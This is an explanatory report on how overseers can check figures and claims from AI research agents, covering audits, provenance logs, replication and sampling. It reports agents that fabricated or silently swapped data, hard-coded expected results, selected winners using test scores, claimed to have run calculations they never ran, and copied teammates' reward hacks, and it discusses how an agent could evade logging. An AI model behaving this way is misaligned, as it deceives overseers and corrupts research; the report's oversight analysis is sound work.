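### Editors who asked for the data

In *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020) reports on the 180 manuscripts he handled as editor-in-chief of the neuroscience journal *Molecular Brain* between early 2017 and September 2019. He asked for raw data on 41 of them before sending them to reviewers. Authors withdrew 21 of these without supplying any data. He rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient, and accepted one. In seven of the 19, the raw data did not match the reported results.

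These numbers don't apply to papers in general, because Miyakawa asked only when something looked "too beautiful to be true", such as very short error bars on a small sample. Other journals later published 14 of the 40 papers. He requested data for 12 of them, all in journals that required or recommended sharing data with readers. Ten requests got no answer and one was refused. In response to the last, he received one sample per condition, although there should have been six.

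Authors often fail to share data even after promising to. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak asked for the data behind 1,792 papers that had offered it to readers. Only 254 authors replied, and 6.8% of all those asked supplied the data.

### What missing data does and does not prove

Miyakawa suspects that some of the missing data never existed. He estimated from informal Twitter polls that more than a quarter of the 180 manuscripts might involve fabrication, but the respondents had not seen the manuscripts. He concedes that some authors may not have wanted to gather their files, or may have preferred a less demanding journal.

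For *Data is not available upon request*, Hussey (2025) requested the data behind 52 psychology papers and met several ordinary obstacles. One researcher had accidentally wiped a laptop, and others had retired or left academia. One author was listed in their paper as the person to ask for the data but had never had it.

Missing data should make an overseer more suspicious when honest researchers usually supply their data. Suppose that 5% of results are fabricated and that fabricators never supply data. If honest researchers supply data 7% of the time, missing data raises the probability of fabrication from 5% to only 5.4%. If they supply it 99% of the time, missing data raises the probability to 84%.

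A research agent can be much closer to the second case if the overseer tells it at the start to save everything. The data won't be lost because a researcher retired or changed email address, though a script can still overwrite a file, and a cloud provider may erase a rented computer when the job ends. Requiring data in advance also helps with human researchers. Hussey cites a study of the journal *Cognition*, where the share of papers with open data rose from 22% to 62% after the journal made it compulsory.

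The overseer often doesn't need to know why the data are missing, because a figure without data is unverified, and that is reason enough not to pay for a larger trial. But having the data doesn't prove the figure is sound, because an agent can invent a data file as easily as a number in a table.

### Four tests of two research systems

In the main experiment on what logs reveal about research agents, done in 2025, researchers tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist for four faults. They then measured how well an AI auditor could find such faults with and without the logs. For the tests, they invented a task in which a model classifies sequences of colored shapes by a fixed rule. Because they had made the data, they could control its difficulty and calculate the best score a legitimate method could be expected to reach.

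In a test for poor benchmark choice, each system planned its project 1,000 times and was offered 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty. Agent Laboratory did not favor easy datasets. In 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever order the list was in. This is careless, but it doesn't systematically inflate the results. The AI Scientist did favor easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each, choosing from the easiest level 47.1% of the time, compared with 18.0% when it could not.

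Data leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training and inflates the test score. In one study, researchers corrupted 20% or 30% of the labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest leakage. They ran each AI system 20 times and found none of the leakage they were looking for.

The researchers also found that in four runs, which scored between 97% and 100%, The AI Scientist had used a sample of the supplied data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory used only a subset in one run and generated data in another, and neither paper disclosed this. A plot of these scores could be accurate, but it would show results from a different test from the one the researchers had set.

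To test for metric misuse, the researchers supplied two equally valid accuracy measures. One gave more weight to sequences with more distinct shapes, and the other to sequences with more distinct colors. They could corrupt the labels of particular sequences to lower the score on either measure, then see whether the system reported only the better one.

They found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but the order of the measures in the prompt affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported. When the shape measure came first, it reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, whether or not that measure looked better. When the color measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three runs, too few to establish a pattern, it reported only the better-looking measure. The AI Scientist reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used substitutes such as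 training loss.

The final test checked whether the systems used test results to choose a winner. Researchers normally choose among models by their scores on validation data and keep the test data for one final measurement. The team took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects, choosing ones that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. It then made a second version in which it reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. Each system chose a winner 200 times from each version.

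| System | Chose the best candidate: original scores | Chose the best candidate: reversed test scores | Chose the worst candidate: original scores | Chose the worst candidate: reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

"Best" and "worst" refer to training and validation scores, which stayed the same. Both systems used the test scores, since a system that ignored them would have chosen the same candidates both times, and The AI Scientist relied on them heavily. Real test scores rarely conflict with validation scores this sharply, so 49.0% is not the share of The AI Scientist's papers with inflated results. But a plot of the chosen candidate's test score will tend to be too favorable, for the same reason that a plot of the best of 20 seeds is.

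### What the logs and code added

The researchers then built an auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault. The auditor judged each project twice, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. The table gives its accuracy (the share of projects it classified correctly) and its true positive rate (the share of faulty projects it caught). Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

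| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | True positive rate, paper alone | True positive rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 87.0% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 83.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Selection after seeing test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 47.0% | 78.3% |

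The auditor did little better than chance when it had only the paper. That would be expected if the evidence is in the files and not in the paper, and even a better model would then struggle to find it from the paper alone. The auditor always received the logs and code together, so the experiment doesn't show which helped more.

Even with all the files, the auditor flagged 30.0% of the projects that did not have the fault, down from 44.3% with the paper alone. If one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct, so a flag justifies looking at a project but not rejecting it. The researchers also had to plant some faults by hand, including the data leakage, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The auditor is now an old model, and it assessed whole projects rather than figures.

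Some apparent false alarms may be useful. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes a sample of 20 flags that an automated auditor raised on scientific code that had passed its tests. Some pointed to real differences between the code and its instructions, and others arose from contradictions in the benchmark.

### The files behind one plot

An overseer doesn't need every file an agent has written to check one plot, but does need the following.

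| File | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|
| A list of every run, including crashes and abandoned runs | Whether the plot leaves any out |
| A list of exclusions, with the reason and time of each | Whether the agent excluded runs after seeing their scores |
| The settings of each run | Whether both methods had the same data, training time and tuning |
| The random seeds | Whether the plotted seeds are the ones the agent planned to use |
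| The exact code version for each run | Whether the agent changed the method or the scoring partway through |
| The raw data and the results table | Whether the averages and error bars follow from the measurements |
| The plotting script | Which file it reads, what it filters or smooths, and whether anyone typed in a value |

An overseer can use these files to find out why the new method in the earlier example appears to beat the baseline by 71.1% to 70.0%. If the method is really better, the list should contain 20 runs that average 71.1%. If the agent trained 60 seeds and plotted the best 20, it should also contain 40 runs with lower scores. If the agent invented the scores, it should contain no matching runs.

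The seed numbers alone can hint that some runs were left out. An overseer has more reason to ask about missing runs when a plot uses seeds 3, 8, 17, 41 and so on than when it uses seeds 0 to 19.

When a language model decides which experiment to run next, the overseer also needs a record of that decision. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) recommends recording the model's version, its exact input and settings, the rule for turning its output into a decision, and the action that followed. Without these details, the overseer may be able to tell from the log that the agent abandoned an experiment, but not whether it had already received the test score.

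Someone also has to connect the files to the figure. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a checklist in which authors list figure and table results and identify the code that produces each one. The auditing agent then doesn't have to guess which of many scripts drew a plot. A research agent could fill in the same checklist as it works.

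### Linking a plotted point to its run

A provenance record can make these connections automatically. The usual standard is *PROV-DM* (2013), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes its three core classes. An entity is a piece of data, such as a results file. An activity is a process, such as a training run. An agent is the person or software responsible for an activity. The record states which entities each activity used and produced, so a reader can trace a result back to the data and processes behind it.

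Consider the earlier plot in which the accuracy for 20,000 training images was 69.8% instead of 66.3%, because the script had read the results of a larger network. A detailed PROV record would let an overseer trace the point in four steps:

1. The plotting script took 69.8 from the second row of a results table.
2. An averaging script calculated that row from five score files.
3. Five training runs, each with its own identifier, produced those files.
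4. The settings for all five runs specify the large network, although the plot's label says "standard network".

The numerical claim checker described earlier has to infer this link from matching values and words, while a provenance record contains it directly. But if the record lists only the results file that the figure came from, the overseer still doesn't know which row the script used. The simplest solution is to keep the run identifiers in every table, including the one that the plotting script reads.

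Ding and colleagues distinguish provenance records from run trackers, which log individual runs but not how the runs are related. A tracker could show that all five runs took place but not that their average was mislabeled. *PROV-AGENT* extends the standard to cover an AI agent's prompts, responses and decisions. This matters when one agent's mistaken output becomes another's input.

YouRA, the system by Woo and colleagues that scans for mock data, keeps a simpler record. A central file lists each hypothesis, whether it passed its required tests, and where to find the evidence. It also stores the time and source of each change. When a hypothesis fails, the system writes a separate report, so an overseer can learn of failures that a figure of the final results might omit. In one published example, the new method scored 71.3% against a baseline of 78.6%, and the report lists the likely causes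 and the decision to redesign the method.

Across 30 projects, the system archived 86 failures that sent it back to redesign a hypothesis or start again with a new question. It doesn't archive smaller failures that it repairs on the spot, though other logs may mention them. The unarchived failures can include fabricated outputs that its detector catches, which an overseer would probably want to know about. The published excerpt of the central file links hypotheses to files but doesn't link plotted points to runs, so an overseer would still need the plotting script to make that connection.

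The record seems to improve the work. When Woo and colleagues removed the central file, the average overall score from four AI judges fell by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. Access to each paper's code and results also allowed two AI analyzers to check what data the experiments had used. Both concluded that the experiments used real data in 27 of YouRA's 30 papers, compared with 17 of 30 for The AI Scientist v2 and 11 of 30 for MLR-Agent, the system supplied with the benchmark. Almost all the other papers used artificial data, which can be legitimate if the paper says so.

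### Long logs and private data

A complete log can be too long for a person to read or for a language model to take in at once. The judges in the YouRA study received the code, result files and logs along with each paper. When the material was too long for a judge, the researchers cut it from the end until it fit, so the judge might never see the last failure in a log. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) notes that provenance data also become harder to analyze as projects grow, and proposes an AI agent that answers questions about the data.

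To check one plot, an overseer often needs only a list of every run that used the plotted method and dataset, with each run's start time, seed, score and whether it appears in the figure. For an experiment with 60 runs, the list is 60 lines long. It is safer to get this list from an ordinary database search than from a language model's summary, which might leave out a run.

Privacy can also restrict access. Raw data may include medical records or customers' messages, and logs may contain passwords or some of the same data. An overseer may have to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement or rely on an auditor who has access. Some researchers Hussey contacted agreed to share their data privately but not publicly.

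A run log can withhold private data and still show the experiment's history. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) cites a proposal to preserve the identity of each recorded event even when readers aren't allowed to see its contents. An overseer could then confirm, for example, that an agent ran 60 analyses of patient data and reported one, without seeing any patient's record. Someone with access to the data would still have to check whether the reported analysis was right.

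### Who wrote the record?

A data file is weak evidence if the agent could have written anything in it. The agent can save an invented score under the correct label and add a log entry for a training run that never happened, so that the table, figure and log all agree. In YouRA, every agent reads from and writes to the central file. A separate model, GPT-5.2, selects the system's next step, but it receives only a short summary of that file and a pointer to the latest output, so it can't confirm that the entries are true.

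Having a different model check the work only partly solves this problem. *ARIS* (2026) recommends that a model from a different family compare a paper's claims with the raw evidence, looking for problems such as "phantom results", which are numbers that don't match the output files. This should help if models from the same family tend to miss the same mistakes. But the second model still reads files that the first one could have written, so its evidence isn't independent.

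The better solution is for the surrounding system to keep the record. A research agent runs programs by sending commands to other software, often called a harness, which runs them and returns the output. The harness can log every command, its start and end times, its output and any error, and store the log where the agent can't edit it. It can also record a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, for each result file. If the agent later changes a score in the file, the file will no longer match the recorded hash.

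*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports ten confirmed cases in which a model claimed to have run a calculation that it had never run. Two experts checked each claim against the code that the harness had actually executed and its output. The researchers found the claims by searching models' answers for certain wording, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens.

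A harness can record what ran, but not whether the experiment was sensible. If a script generates random numbers and labels them as accuracy scores, the log will correctly show that the script ran and produced the file. To detect this, somebody has to read the code or re-execute it with a trusted scoring program. A log could also reveal p-hacking advice like the advice Meta's A/B testing agent gave, but only to someone who looked for it.

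The harness also has to be the agent's only way to run experiments. An agent with access to a second computer could try 60 seeds there and repeat only the best 20 through the harness. Computing bills, which the agent doesn't write, offer a rough check on the number of runs. If each run takes two hours on one processor, 20 runs should use about 40 processor-hours. A bill for six processor-hours would suggest that most of the runs never happened, and a bill for 120 that the agent ran about 40 more than it reported.

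## What does redrawing or rerunning a figure establish?

An overseer who doesn't want to rely on an agent's own account can repeat part of the work. There are four main checks, and each usually costs more than the one before it:

1. Replotting means drawing the figure again from the agent's results table, using new code.
2. Recomputing means calculating the results table again from the raw data.
3. Rerunning means executing the agent's experiment code again with the same settings and random seeds.
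4. Retesting means checking the claim itself with new seeds, new data or a differently designed experiment.

In the image-classifier example, replotting and recomputing would take seconds of computing time, while repeating all 40 two-hour training runs would take 80 processor-hours. Retesting can take far more work, because somebody may have to find new data or design a new experiment. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) includes 39 tasks of this kind, in which agents test claims from social and behavioral science without being given the new data.

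### What each check can catch

The table assumes that the checker writes fresh code for any averaging and plotting, and compares the new figure with the original at the end of every check.

| Fault | Replot | Recompute | Rerun | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted axis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score hard-coded in the plotting script | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score typed into a raw data file | No | No | Yes | Yes |
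| Score hard-coded in the experiment code | No | No | No | Yes, with new code |
| Misattributed number | If the table's labels are right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong exclusion | No | If the data include the dropped runs | If the run log lists the dropped runs | Usually |
| Selected seed | No | If the data include the other runs | If the run log lists the other runs | Yes, with enough new seeds |
| Flawed experiment | No | No | No | If the new design avoids the flaw |

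An invented score is harder to catch the earlier it enters the process. If the agent typed it into the plotting script, redrawing the figure from the data file will give a bar of a different height. If the agent typed it into the data file, rerunning the experiment will give a different score. But if the experiment code prints 71% whatever the model does, rerunning that code will give 71% again. The audit described in *ScientistOne* (2026) avoids this problem by running the submitted solution through the official scoring program and comparing the result with the score in the paper, allowing for some noise.

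Rerunning doesn't expose a lucky seed either, but training enough new seeds can. In the earlier example, an agent plotted the best 20 of 60 seeds, which averaged 71.1% instead of 70%. If the overseer trains five new seeds, their average has about a 61% chance of being significantly lower than the plotted one. With 20 new seeds, the chance is about 98%. A failed retest doesn't show whether the agent selected seeds, the agent invented scores, or the person doing the retest made a mistake.

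A check that reuses an experiment's design won't reveal flaws in that design. For example, rerunning the code behind The AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper would have repeated the overlap between its training and test sets and reproduced the score. The team found the overlap by reading the code, which is a useful addition to all four checks.

For the same reason, a matching number should not count as a successful check on its own. *RECLAIM* (2026), a test of whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, tells its auditor to give zero to a correct value that the auditor can't trace to an execution. The auditor has to find the command that produced the number and evidence that the command ran, and also looks for results files that came with the code and that the agent never regenerated. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) has a similar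 rule for individual figures and tables. An agent can mark a figure as matched only when all the required evidence exists and external checks accept it. If the data are unavailable, the figure stays unmatched and the agent records why.

### Right numbers from the wrong code

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, measured how often this kind of problem is present even when the numbers have been reproduced. They built an auditing system called ReAgent and tested it on the output of AutoSOTA, an automated research system that searches for better-performing AI models. AutoSOTA's developers had released 188 repositories, each of which was supposed to contain a report, the code and the experimental results.

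Shen and colleagues could not audit 92 of the 188 repositories, because the dataset or a trained model was unavailable for 79, the source code for 10 and the report for 3. They treated these 92 as unverifiable, not as dishonest, and studied the other 96. Their results may therefore not apply to the repositories they excluded.

ReAgent first reads the report, lists its claims and looks for the code behind each one. It then runs the relevant experiments and compares the results with the reported ones. It is allowed to repair a broken file path or install missing software, but not to change the method.

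Rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported metrics in 33 of the 96 repositories, but in eight of those 33, the code did not match the report's claims. An overseer who only reran the experiments would have approved all eight. ReAgent caught seven of them by reading the code.

Of the 96 repositories, 28 had at least one problem of this kind. In ten, the method in the code differed substantially from the one in the report, and in seven, test data or correct answers had leaked into training or tuning. Only one had hard-coded results. One report credited one technique with reducing an error measure from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used another. A bar chart of those two errors could have bars of the right height but be labeled with the wrong method.

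Many experiments in the other 63 repositories failed for practical reasons, such as missing data or a broken evaluation script, so these repositories should not all be counted as false results. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got only 30.66. ReAgent could not run the full method because the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page. It therefore labeled the result "Blocked" instead of "Mismatched". Any overseer who reruns agents' work should make the same distinction.

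Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with the general-purpose coding agent Codex and with a version of the 2025 auditor that looked for leakage and similar faults in the work of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist. All three auditors used GPT-5.4. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Auditor | Faulty repositories caught (of 28) | Sound repositories flagged (of 68) | Correct about whether the results reproduced | Correct on both questions |
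|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 91% | 71% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 79% | 35% |
| Adapted 2025 auditor | 28 | 66 | Not tested | Not tested |

The adapted auditor caught every faulty repository, but it flagged 94 of the 96, so its flags barely distinguish faulty repositories from sound ones. ReAgent did much better, though about two in five of its flags were still false alarms. Its accuracy at judging the code was 78%, compared with the 71% it would have scored by calling every repository sound. It was more reliable at judging whether the results reproduced. The ReAgent team assigned the labels for this comparison itself, with Claude models suggesting possible faults, and all the repositories came from one research system.

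### Getting the expected plot without testing the claim

Retesting can also fail, because a checker can produce the expected plot without doing the experiment properly. The clearest examples come from Falck, Sabri and colleagues in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026). They took 100 papers on machine learning and AI for science, blacked out one results figure at a time, and asked agents to reproduce the missing figure by running experiments. The resulting 310 tasks are called Replica. For each task, an agent had the rest of the paper, an hour, and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the original experiment was too large, the agent was supposed to run a smaller but faithful version.

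The team used 242 of the tasks to train Faraday, a fairly small language model that plans the research and gives the programming to Codex. The team compared this agent with two stronger models working alone, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Some of the comparison agents hard-coded what the figure was meant to test. One missing figure came from a paper about Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills by exploring. The figure tests whether those skills help with new tasks. Claude's best attempt skipped the exploration and wrote the library by hand, including skills that solved the new tasks. Another figure tests improvements that a system discovers by repeatedly modifying itself. The comparison agent hard-coded a supposedly discovered improvement and never ran the search.

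In a third case, a neural network was supposed to learn precise timing. GPT-5.5 used the network's starting values and extra training signals to steer it toward the right behavior, then picked a checkpoint that showed the desired result. Faraday's coding assistant also tried to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

An axis label can describe an experiment that did not happen. One figure tests how well a model trained on materials at low temperature works at high temperature. GPT-5.5 sampled both sets of data from the same generator, which had no temperature setting, so the temperature change labeled on its plot was not in the data.

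A checker who looked only at the shape of these plots would count them all as successful retests. The team chose the examples from the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

### How the judge scored a reproduced figure

Falck and colleagues needed a judge that would notice such shortcuts. For each task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a scoring guide without seeing the original figure, so that the guide would focus on the paper's claim and not on details such as axis ranges. GPT-5.5 then applied the guide. It could see the original figure, the new one, the code and a full record of the agent's work, and it had ten minutes to investigate, which could include running the code again. It gave a score from 0 to 1 on each of five questions and averaged them:

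- Does the new figure look like the original?
- Does it support the paper's claim?
- Does the code carry out the experiment that the paper describes?
- Did the agent make good use of its time and computing power?
- Did the agent follow the rules without cheating?

Visual similarity to the original counts for only a fifth of the score, which is sensible, but the judge agreed only modestly with human experts. Participants who had completed or were studying for PhDs ranked six attempts at the same figure, and the team compared their rankings with the judge's using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ was 0.19, which means the judge and the humans agreed on the order of about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for random rankings.

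The humans did not agree much with one another either. Their τ was 0.30, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. The team had deliberately picked tasks on which its judge disagreed with a simpler one, so agreement might be higher on ordinary tasks. When the two judges disagreed about a pair, humans sided with the more detailed judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

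This judge scored Faraday above both other agents on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the 68 tasks Faraday had not trained on. But the team had trained Faraday using the same kind of judge, so some of the lead may come from learning what this kind of judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 comparisons, but these included only attempts where the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead. Faraday's average scores for following the rules and implementing the paper's method were about the same as Claude's. The hard-coding examples are therefore better evidence of a danger in retesting than evidence that Faraday is more honest.

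### Why rules about honest figures made little difference

An easier solution would be to tell the agent not to take these shortcuts. The team tried this with GPT-5.5. Over 24 rounds, Claude Opus 4.8 read the earlier attempts and the judge's comments, then rewrote GPT-5.5's instructions.

The final version includes good rules for figures. It tells the agent to draw every point from the results file, show the full range even where the method fails, and label the axes with the quantities it measured. It requires at least three seeds with error bars and forbids choosing a seed or stopping point after seeing the results. But the new instructions did not meaningfully improve the average score.

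One likely reason is that the rules addressed problems the agent had mostly stopped having. According to the instructions, figure honesty is "largely solved" and the remaining losses come from misread details, incomplete experiments and stopping too early. An agent can't fix a failed training run by following a rule about axis labels. The overall score averages five questions, so it could also hide a small gain in honesty. The result is weak evidence against using such rules, which take almost no effort to use, but it suggests that an overseer shouldn't expect them to turn a poor replication into a good one.

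### When is a checker independent?

Redrawing or rerunning a figure is a stronger check when the checker is unlikely to repeat the original agent's mistakes. The most obvious way to repeat them is to reuse the agent's code. If the agent's loading function silently drops failed runs, anyone who calls that function will drop them too.

Rewriting the analysis from scratch avoids this, and agents can do it fairly well. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social-science papers, but hid the original code and results. People had already confirmed that the papers' own code reproduced their results. With the best agent, 91% of the recalculated regression coefficients had the same sign as the original, and more than 80% fell within the original's 95% confidence interval.

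A mismatch in such a check is not strong evidence that the original is wrong. The most common cause of the differences seemed to be imprecise descriptions of the analysis in the papers. For example, one paper did not explain which code in its data stood for Democrats, so the agents had to guess. An AI system assigned these causes, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they checked. Results also varied when the same agent repeated the same task, with between 25% and 32% of the matched coefficients differing by more than 1.96 of the original's standard errors. An overseer who gets a mismatch should therefore repeat the reimplementation before concluding that the figure is wrong.

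### Hiding the answer from the checker

A checker that knows the expected result may return it without computing it. Kohler and colleagues found that agents in early versions of their system often copied the original paper's results when they could see them. The final version replaced the numbers in the tables with blanks, searched the logs for forbidden files, and looked for results the agent had typed in rather than calculated.

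Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, measured how agents' results changed when they could see the paper they were reproducing. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code were missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Claude Code and Codex did this every time with only the supplied files. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's success rate on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to take the expected number from the text.

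The researchers then asked the agents to look for reasonable analyses that best matched the published results. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code was right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. For Claude Code, most of the harm therefore seems to come from having the paper rather than from the wording of the request. These rates are imprecise because there were only ten tasks, each repeated three times.

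Access to the paper also slightly raised both agents' accuracy across all 221 tasks, and Codex produced an answer more often. An overseer can keep some of this benefit by giving the checker a description of the method without the results.

The same approach works for figures. Kohler and colleagues gave the agent a description of the axes and a plotting template with no data, and the agent had to fill in the points. They did not report scores for the redrawn figures because they doubted that a vision-language model could compare them fairly. An overseer who has the original agent's results table can avoid this problem by comparing the numbers behind the two plots.

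### Does a different model help?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge the relationship between pairs of sentences. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they count as about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is about 2.2. Adding more such judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges counted as about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

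Neither study involved figures, but the problem could easily arise with them. Ding and colleagues point out that when a model writes a figure's caption, a model from the same family often judges it.

A reviewer from another model family can still help. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

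The result can also depend on which model reviews which. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 26 failing programs by GPT-5.5 and broke 5 working ones, while GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's programs and broke 13. A reviewer that catches more errors does not necessarily improve accuracy more. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports that a model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors, but also rejected 35% of the correct answers and did not significantly improve accuracy. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but improved accuracy.

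*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports the most discouraging result. Ten recent models reviewed one another's code, and none was good enough to serve as the only check. Seven were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The other three were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The reviewers judged the programs from limited information, whereas a checker that recomputes a plotted value has firmer evidence, whichever model it uses.

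Human checkers make mistakes too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims. A third check of the disagreements found that both had made errors.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

A checker can also lose its independence by seeing how the original agent worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported 17 experiments in November on whether agents copy one another's cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. They were told not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

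Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even with an AI reviewer that rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw the cheat in the team's record cheated.

Warnings worked well if they came early. When the record included one cheater and didn't label the cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. In a separate experiment, once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

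These experiments used programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and most used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the safest model may depend on the task. None of the experiments involved checking a figure, but an agent that opens the original workspace to check one is in a similar situation, because it may find a script that fills in missing scores next to a log entry showing that the system accepted the result.

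Starting with a fresh agent seems to reduce the risk. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%. An overseer can start the checker in a workspace that contains only the raw data and a description of the question, and show it the original code only after it has saved its own answer.

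## How should limited checking time be spent?

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. At that pace, an overseer who tried to rerun every figure would soon fall behind, so the overseer has to decide how many figures to check and which ones.

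### How many random checks are enough?

Suppose 5% of an agent's figures are faulty and an overseer checks figures at random. Each check has a 95% chance of landing on a sound figure, so the chance that n checks find no fault is 0.95^n. With 59 checks, this chance is just below 5%, so the overseer has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty figure.

| Share of figures that are faulty | Checks for a 50% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
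|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 11 | 17 |

If the overseer checks 59 figures and finds no faults, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 5% of all the figures are faulty, though some of the unchecked ones may still be wrong.

The table assumes that a check catches every fault. If it catches only half of them, perhaps because the checker replots the results table without looking at the raw data, the overseer needs 119 checks instead of 59. The checks must also be spread across all of the agent's work. Twenty figures from one plotting script may all share a bug or all be free of it, so checking ten of them reveals little about figures from other scripts.

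### Why a pass means less for a longer report

Most overseers have a single report to check. If one of its ten figures is faulty and the overseer checks three at random, the chance of finding the fault is only 30%.

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how much a successful partial check should raise a reader's confidence. In an example with 200 reports of ten figures each, half the reports are sound and half have one faulty figure. If a reader checks three random figures in each report, all 100 sound reports pass, but so do 70 of the faulty ones. A report that passes therefore has a 59% chance (100/170) of being sound, up from 50% before the check.

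Passing a fixed number of checks is weaker evidence that a report is sound when the report is longer. In one example, half the reports are sound, the rest contain two false claims each, and the checker has time to check five claims per report. The checker misses both false claims in 22% of the unsound reports if each report has 10 claims, and in 88% if each has 80. To be at least 80% sure that a report with no errors found is sound, the checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

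Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these predictions by assembling artificial reports from claims already labeled true or false. Because of the labels, every check of a false claim caught it, so the experiment mainly tests the arithmetic, and real checkers would do worse. But the problem applies directly to research agents, which can add dozens of accurate supplementary plots with almost no effort. An overseer with a fixed amount of time can limit the number of figures in a report.

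### Checking the figures that matter most

Random checking is as likely to pick an unimportant figure as an important one. If an overseer is deciding whether to pay for a $50,000 trial based on one figure out of ten, three random checks have only a 30% chance of including that figure, so it makes more sense to check it first.

A rough way to rank the others is to multiply the chance that a figure is wrong by the cost of acting on it if it is, then divide by the time needed to check it. Suppose the decisive figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, an error in it would cost $50,000, and checking it takes two hours. A reliable check prevents an expected loss of $2,500, or $1,250 per hour. A background plot might have a 20% chance of being wrong, but an error in it would cost only $500, and checking it might take half an hour. That check prevents an expected loss of $100, or $200 per hour, even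 though it is four times as likely to find an error.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends a similar division of effort, with automated checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full human review of high-stakes claims. It would also allow lighter oversight for agents that people have already checked extensively in the same field. That seems reasonable as long as the agent stays the same, but checks on an old version of a model don't establish that a new version is reliable.

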